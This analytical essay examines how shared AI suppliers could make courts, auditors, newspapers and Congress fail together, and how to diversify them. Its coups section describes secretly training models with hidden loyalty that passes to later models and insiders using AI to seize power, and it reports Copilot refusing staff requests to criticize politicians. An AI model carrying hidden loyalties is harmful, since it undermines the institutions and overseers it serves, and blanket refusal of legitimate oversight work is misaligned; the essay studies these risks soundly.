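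Changing a model's written rules doesn't immediately change its behavior. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully follow the new Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Publishing the rules therefore gives outsiders some time to object, which users did not have with GPT-4o or Grok, but OpenAI doesn't need the consent of the courts, newspapers or agencies that use its models.

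### Governments as customers

A government can influence several suppliers at once by deciding what it will buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed in July, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because a supplier hasn't complied, the supplier must pay the costs of removing the model.

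The order lets suppliers meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and they need not all take the same approach. Such disclosure could make steering easier to detect.

The order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, which it defines to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Government auditors investigating whether an agency discriminates might therefore use a model bought under standards set by the administration they are investigating. Lawfare also points out that neutrality is hard to enforce because models' answers vary randomly and models have no built-in way to determine what is true. A vague standard gives officials more room to apply it selectively.

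Vought's memo put the order into practice in December 2025. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies must at least ask suppliers for a usage policy, technical summaries, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for details of system prompts, bias tests and changes made to comply with other governments' rules. The Energy Department issued instructions to its purchasing staff in May 2026 (DOE's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05*, 2026).

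The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, later softened its own version. Suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of a draft, such as its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, in effect since October 19, 2026, mostly drops that phrase and the ban on building partisan judgments into models. It asks suppliers for "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual and objective (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

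But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and it can suspend a model's use at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The original order remains in force. On October 20, 2026, a Pentagon purchasing official told the armed services that compliance was mandatory and gave them standard contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

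The order applies to executive agencies, not to Congress, the courts or newspapers. It would affect those checks too if suppliers changed the model they sell to everyone instead of making a separate version for the government. None of these documents shows that a supplier has made that change.

Congress might also find it harder to learn what suppliers had changed. In November 2026, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, Trump signed an order that places the White House between federal contractors and Congress. Agencies can suspend or bar companies that don't comply (Wakeman 2026, *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*). The order would presumably affect AI companies with federal contracts.

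### Seizing power with fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the need for many people's cooperation has protected society from small groups who want to seize power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, as they did in Petrograd in 1917, and civil servants can leak plans or stop working. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

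The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the hidden loyalty could pass to later models it helped build. Or a few people at a leading AI company could keep its most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or hack.

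Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that requires 1,000 people will almost certainly be exposed, while one that requires ten has only about a 10% chance of exposure. Real people are a less reliable check than this calculation suggests, because fear can silence all 1,000 at once. But even frightened people may speak once others do, and a plot that requires only ten has far fewer people who might speak first.

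The argument depends on AI replacing people rather than advising them, but the evidence from courts so far is mostly about advice. American judges often override risk scores, and most of the Pakistani judges' prompts to JudgeGPT asked for explanations. A plotter would also need to control armed force. Davidson and his coauthors reply that a plotter might not need to replace a whole army, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

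Steering can also work on officials who only take advice from a model. The ten officials in the earlier example score an illegal order from 0 to 100 and refuse if the score is above 50. Their average score is 40, and there is an 82% chance that at least one refuses. If they already consult a model and give its advice a weight of 30%, an update that lowers the model's score by 20 points lowers their average by 6, and the chance that at least one refuses falls to 43%.

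Light use of AI therefore protects less against deliberate steering than against ordinary shared errors. If officials give the AI's advice a weight of 30%, their random errors are barely correlated, but a deliberate shift in that advice still moves their judgments by 30% of its size.

### How people steer institutions without AI

People can also steer many institutions from the center, although this usually takes longer and more people can refuse. A president can appoint judges only when seats become vacant. Poland's government took more than four years to gain control of the leadership of both of the country's top courts. Appointees can rule against the party that chose them, as some justices did when the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs.

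Party leaders can act faster because they control what comes to a vote. Republican leaders in the House blocked votes on those tariffs for months but eventually lost one. Media owners may need even less cooperation, as Sinclair's changes at its newly acquired stations showed.

Some human orders spread as quickly as a software update. In October 2026 the State Department told staff in an internal cable to use the term "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and job titles, though not in legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The employees knew what they had been told to do, and the public soon learned about it. But someone using a retrained model may receive no instruction and so have nothing to refuse or leak.

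An update to a shared model could also affect different kinds of institution at the same time. A media owner has no authority over judges, and a president who appoints judges doesn't choose newspaper editors. An elected government can weaken both the courts and the press, as happened in Hungary, but this usually takes several years and happens in public. A supplier that served both could change the advice its model gives them within a day.

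A supplier might be able to steer many institutions with one update, but that doesn't show how often it would succeed. Sinclair's managers could require stations to air a segment, while a model's supplier can't make a judge accept the model's advice. Human steering has repeatedly changed what institutions did. The Grok and GPT-4o cases show that one change can alter the answers a model gives many people, but not that it changed the decisions of a court, legislature or audit office.

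### What could limit a bad update?

Using several suppliers is a strong safeguard against this danger. In the earlier example, if each of the four checks used a different company's model and only one company released the bad update, all four would fail together on 0.7% of abuses that week instead of 66%. Several suppliers offer less protection against errors that rival models learned from the same data, a government that can pressure all the suppliers, or a software company that adds the same hidden prompt to several models.

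There seems to be no public count of how many courts, legislatures, auditors and newspapers share an AI supplier. The GSA's June 2026 draft was meant for government-wide contracts (Alston Privacy), which suggests a wide reach within the executive branch but doesn't show which models agencies use. In the Pakistani trial, 1,377 judges had an assistant built on OpenAI's models, but judges are only one kind of check.

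Institutions can also keep using a fixed version of a model, either by getting the supplier to agree not to change it or by running a downloaded copy on their own computers. They could then adopt new versions at different times. An institution that waited a month before updating would have avoided the GPT-4o problem, which OpenAI discovered within three days. But fixed versions keep their old mistakes, and suppliers eventually retire them. The institution would also need to control the system prompt, because changing it can change a model's answers without retraining, as happened with Grok.

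Local settings can help, but a new version may apply the same instructions differently. In the Kleros test, the models received the same decision rules as human jurors, yet the two versions of Claude still differed on how much a customer had to prove.

A better precaution is to run a new version on old cases before using it. A court that repeated the Kleros test would see that 10 of the 11 changed decisions favored the same side. Rarer changes take more cases to detect. If an update changes 1% of decisions, a test on 100 randomly chosen cases has a 37% chance of missing the change entirely, while a test on 500 has less than a 1% chance. Even 500 ordinary cases could miss a change that appears only when a particular official's name comes up, so testers should include politically sensitive cases and vary the names.

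Suppliers' warnings can arrive too late. The GSA clause gives suppliers seven days to report changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or make answers less truthful, but OpenAI released and withdrew its GPT-4o update in about five days. Suppliers also can't report problems they haven't noticed, and OpenAI hadn't expected a major change from the update. A change like the stricter standard of proof in the Kleros test might not have to be reported at all, because a supplier could say the new standard was neither biased nor less accurate.

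Finally, developers can train models to refuse unlawful requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. If this training works, every copy could refuse the same illegal order, whereas a government can often find some people who will obey. But a model that sees only a small part of an illegal plan may not recognize that the plan is illegal, and someone who controls training could remove the refusal from every future copy. Institutions that rely on these refusals therefore need outsiders to test each new version and need several people at the developer to approve each change.

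## Could AI make checks more independent than human staffing does?

A judge, an editor and an auditor may all hesitate to accuse a minister because they support his party, hope for promotion, share his friends or fear him. An AI model can't be promoted and has no friends in the ministry. If officials took advice from models free of these pressures, their institutions might fail together less often than they do now.

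How much less depends on the models' own errors. In the earlier example, two officials blended their private views with advice from the same model. Suppose they consult different models instead. The correlation between the errors in their final judgments is then

(c × w² + r × (1 − w)²) / (w² + (1 − w)²)

where w is the weight they give the advice, r is the correlation between their private errors, and c is the correlation between the two models' errors. As before, the formula assumes that the models' errors are about as large as the officials' and unrelated to them.

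The result is a weighted average of r and c, so AI makes the officials more independent whenever the models' errors are less correlated than the officials' own. Suppose party and fear already produce a correlation of 0.5 between the officials' errors, and each official gives the AI's advice half the weight. The correlation falls to 0.35 if c is 0.2, but rises to 0.65 if c is 0.8.

### Advice from something with no career

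Some influences that sway people seem to have little effect on models. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken. It was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. Sympathy for the defendant did not, although it had influenced the human judges at the margins, as Posner explains in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

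A strong attachment to precedent can also be dangerous. If a government has packed the highest court, lower-court judges who dislike that court's rulings may look for reasons not to apply them, while a model like this one might apply them every time.

Some biases can also be stronger in models than in people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed models less than it swayed people, but that models had a stronger tendency to see victims as especially virtuous. If several checks use models with the same bias, that bias becomes a new common cause of failure.

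Neither experiment tested fear, ambition or party loyalty, which matter more here. A model can't be afraid, but it learned from text by people who sometimes were afraid. If a country's newspapers avoided a subject for years, a model trained on their archives may know little about it. The models' errors would then resemble the officials', contrary to the formula's assumption. If each model's errors correlated at 0.3 with each official's, the correlation that fell from 0.5 to 0.35 would return to 0.5.

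The companies that supply models do have something to lose, because they need customers and government goodwill. The US House of Representatives bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), Copilot refuses staff requests to criticize parties, politicians or political groups. This limit may keep partisan attacks out of official work, but an aide investigating a president's conduct may need such criticism.

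Models also tend to follow instructions. In the data-analysis experiment, adding one instruction usually changed an AI agent's verdict, so an official who is afraid of a particular answer can word the question to avoid it.

Somebody still has to act on what a model finds. Hungary set up an anti-corruption watchdog, the Integrity Authority, in 2022 because the European Union demanded it. Its head, Ferenc Biró, said in June 2026 that two ministers had told him two years earlier not to do his job, after his staff inspected the national hospital directorate, and that ministries then restricted the authority's access to information. In January 2025 investigators raided its office and searched his home, and prosecutors accused him of misusing an official car. Biró denies the charges, and the former ministers reject his account, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian anti-graft chief claims Orban-era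 ministers interfered in corruption probes* (2026).

Biró said he had kept largely silent because he feared that an open fight with the government would destroy the authority. He spoke out after Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election. Biró told the Financial Times that the authority has built an AI system that can monitor the country's economic transactions in real time (Dunai, *AI used to hunt Viktor Orbán's alleged corruption*). Such a system could flag a suspicious contract whoever was in power. But under Orbán, Biró would have decided whether to publish the finding while fearing for the authority, and ministries could have withheld the data. The European Commission reports that a Hungarian law adopted in June 2026 aims to remove obstacles to the authority's work.

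### Reading what nobody had time to read

A check that lacks the resources to examine the evidence has to rely on someone else's account of it. Courts do this with default judgments, which they give to the party that sued when the other side doesn't respond. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles, so the court usually hears only from the company trying to collect. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each file, which averages about 55 pages, and have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time.

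Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments for *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. They also found that 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32% had errors that the company suing should have corrected before judgment.

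The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to design an AI assistant. For each requirement, the software retrieves the most relevant pages, and a language model picks out relevant quotes and tables. The software searches the original file for each of these and discards any it can't find. The reviewer sees a recommendation next to the highlighted evidence. Confirming a payment date on a highlighted page is much quicker than finding it in 55 pages, so a reviewer can check a claim that the court might otherwise approve without reading.

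In an experiment with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. The gains were largest where reviewers had to search many pages. The assistant cut errors by 62% when they checked whether the evidence supported the balance owed, and cut the time by 34% when they checked whether the company had sued soon enough. It barely improved accuracy when they checked whether the amount requested matched the original complaint.

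However, much of the improvement over the court's record came without AI. The court had rejected none of the requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Students without the assistant rejected 73% of the cases with such defects, and students with it rejected 82%, a difference of one review out of 11. Both groups had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The assistant more clearly reduced false alarms. When students looked for these serious defects, they wrongly rejected 9% of valid cases with the assistant and 18% without it.

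The reported times imply that a full review took about 5.8 minutes without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. A court with 30,000 requests a year would need about 900 more hours annually to spend 5.8 minutes on each request instead of the present four, or roughly half of one attorney's working year. Los Angeles could probably get much of the improvement by hiring one more person. AI would matter more where files run to thousands of pages.

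A debt case isn't usually an abuse of power, but other checks have the same problem. Judges decide on search warrants after hearing only from the police, and auditors often begin with accounts that a ministry prepared. If easier searching let each institution examine the original records, fewer would depend on one official account, the way many did before the Iraq war.

### Auditors, reporters and congressional staff

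Some watchdogs already use AI this way. *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit* (Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netherlands Court of Audit report on public money for energy saving. Dutch law requires large energy users to make any energy-saving investment that pays for itself within five years. The auditors relied heavily on AI to find where public incentives overlapped with measures that businesses had to take anyway.

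Five winners and three finalists of the 2026 Pulitzer Prizes for journalism disclosed that they had used AI, a record number, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. The Associated Press used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology. After floods in Kerr County, Texas, in 2025, the Wall Street Journal downloaded all the public minutes, agendas and transcripts on the county's website, then used an internal AI tool to summarize every page and find records of earlier floods (IT之家's *报告称2026普利策奖5个获奖和3个入围项目披露使用AI创新高* (2026)). Reporters could then check what had come up in years of local meetings without relying on the county's own account.

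These descriptions show that searching has become easier, but none shows what the auditors or reporters would have missed without AI. A count of additional abuses exposed would be stronger evidence.

AI can also make checks depend more on the same sources. A Republican aide told reporters that his congressional subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. If a newspaper asks the same model whom to interview, Congress and the press may hear from the same experts and overlook the same critics.

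### When the government has more to search

Governments can use these tools too, and usually have more data. In September 2026 the US housing department was about to start using AI to analyze every payment its grant recipients make (FedScoop, *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns*, 2026). Housing and technology experts worried that officials would use the tool for political ends. An organization that criticizes the department could have its spending examined more closely than the department's own.

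The House adopted AI quickly partly to keep pace with the executive branch, according to people familiar with its operations who spoke to The Washington Post (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer). But Congress can't keep pace just by buying better models if the executive controls the files. When members of Congress reviewed the unredacted Epstein files, they had to use Justice Department computers in a department annex while its staff watched, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal. Members can't load files into their own AI tools under those conditions. Photographs later suggested that the department had also been tracking members' searches (Tucker and Richer, in *Raskin accuses Justice Department of spying on lawmakers reviewing Epstein files*).

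Making records easier to search therefore helps most when they are already public, a court can order a government to hand them over, or somebody leaks them.

### Choosing advisers who differ

A country whose judges, editors and senior officials attended the same few universities would need decades to change that, but an institution can switch to another AI model in a day. It can also write its own instructions for the model and choose which documents the model searches.

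Different models can give very different advice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came along and the other party would be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time.

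However, models that disagree don't necessarily protect anyone. If one smoke alarm always rings and another never does, they are never both wrong, but neither is any use for detecting a fire. Varied models are useful only if each is also accurate, and a question such as whether to break a contract may have no correct answer to measure accuracy against.

Models agreed much more on a question with a known answer. When Arbel and Hoffman tested predictions of missing contract terms, people disagreed with one another far more than models from different families did. Buying different brands of model may therefore do more to vary the values behind a decision than to vary the facts that models overlook, and an abuse of power can depend on either.

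Institutions can measure some of these differences before they buy a model. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had 32 models decide Supreme Court cases and placed them on the same ideological scale as 15 justices. Two checks could use such a scale to avoid choosing models that lean the same way.

Asking models for variety also helps, since those asked for a varied set of essays produced many more distinct arguments. A single dissenting AI adviser helped people keep a correct answer when most of the advisers were wrong. An institution that combines several models should therefore show its staff any dissenting answer as well as the average.

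### Training models that rarely fail together

In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold use mathematics to study whether developers can create several accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same case. They consider yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a contract is fraudulent.

The simplest method is to train each model on separate data. If four models trained this way each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a particular contract, all four are wrong only 0.01% of the time.

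Developers often have only one set of data. What they can achieve with it depends on why the models make mistakes. Training usually involves random choices, so two models can differ even when they learn from the same examples. If a mistake comes from those choices, training again with new ones may correct it. For cases where a single model is right more than half the time, Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of all k models being wrong is at most

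(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that one model is wrong about the case, and ρ (rho) measures the instability of the training method, meaning how often it would give a different answer about the case if the developer kept the same random choices but drew new data. With q = 5%, ρ = 0.01% and four models, the limit is about 0.015%, compared with 5% if four institutions shared one model. In this example, the guarantee holds for at least 99% of the data sets the developer might have drawn. In the rest, all four models could fail together.

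Training models with new random choices doesn't help when the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one contract in 1,000 involves a particular kind of fraud. A random set of 1,000 contracts has a 37% chance of containing no examples, and every model trained on that set may miss the fraud. With 5,000 contracts, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases better training methods can't, in general, remove the need for more data.

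Stable training methods also need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that separate data sets are usually more practical for anyone who needs only a few models. They add that when the amount of data is fixed, two models trained on separate halves will often fail together less than two copies of one model trained on everything, although each is weaker on its own. An audit office and an anti-corruption agency could therefore train their fraud detectors on different past cases.

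This would be harder with today's language models, because few institutions train one from scratch. They usually buy a model that a company has already trained on much of the internet, and may then adapt it with their own records. Cohen and colleagues leave for future work the question of what happens when separately trained models share such a component. If the shared component contains the blind spot, training on separate records may not remove it.

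### Where are the conditions met?

AI is likely to make two checks more independent only if they use separate suppliers, examine separate evidence, employ people who can disagree with a model, and regularly test for shared errors. Some institutions meet some of these conditions.

Congressional staff in both chambers can choose among Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and House staff can also use Anthropic's Claude. But Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the inspector general for veterans' affairs also uses Copilot to review interview transcripts and other inspection evidence. Congress relies on inspectors general to report problems inside agencies, so a weakness in Copilot could affect both the inspection and the hearing that follows.

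Other public bodies may hardly compare suppliers at all. British public bodies have signed more than 280 AI contracts without competition since Labour took office, according to data in Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026). This suggests that few were looking for variety, though it doesn't show that they all chose the same supplier.

Newsrooms come closest to having separate evidence. The leaked documents that the Associated Press obtained didn't depend on an official account. Public records are less independent because officials decide what to write down, but reporters who read all of them depend less on what a spokesperson chooses to mention.

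New York Times reporters investigating how the US financial regulator had policed cryptocurrency spent months reading and classifying more than 10,000 documents before using GPT-5 to check their work. They could disagree with the model because they already had their own view of every case when they saw its output. In the Los Angeles experiment, students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted errors that unaided students avoided.

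Congress does less well on this condition. In 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted a summary of a defense bill amendment with the words "Claude responded" still in its first line, apparently because nobody had read that line carefully. Most staff who spoke to reporters said they didn't know the rules on AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office does unannounced spot checks, but these test whether staff follow its policy, not whether its tools make the same errors as anyone else's.

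No court, newspaper or audit office seems to have published regular tests of whether its AI tools make the same errors as another check's, so probably no pair of checks meets all four conditions today. An audit office could run such a test without much difficulty by planting a known fraud in each of 500 old files and running them through its own AI tool and a newspaper's. If each tool missed 10% of the frauds and their errors were independent, both would miss about five of the 500. If their errors correlated at 0.5, both would miss about 28. The office should also give the files to auditors and reporters working without AI. If the auditors and reporters missed the same 40 frauds, the two tools would be an improvement even with a correlation of 0.5.
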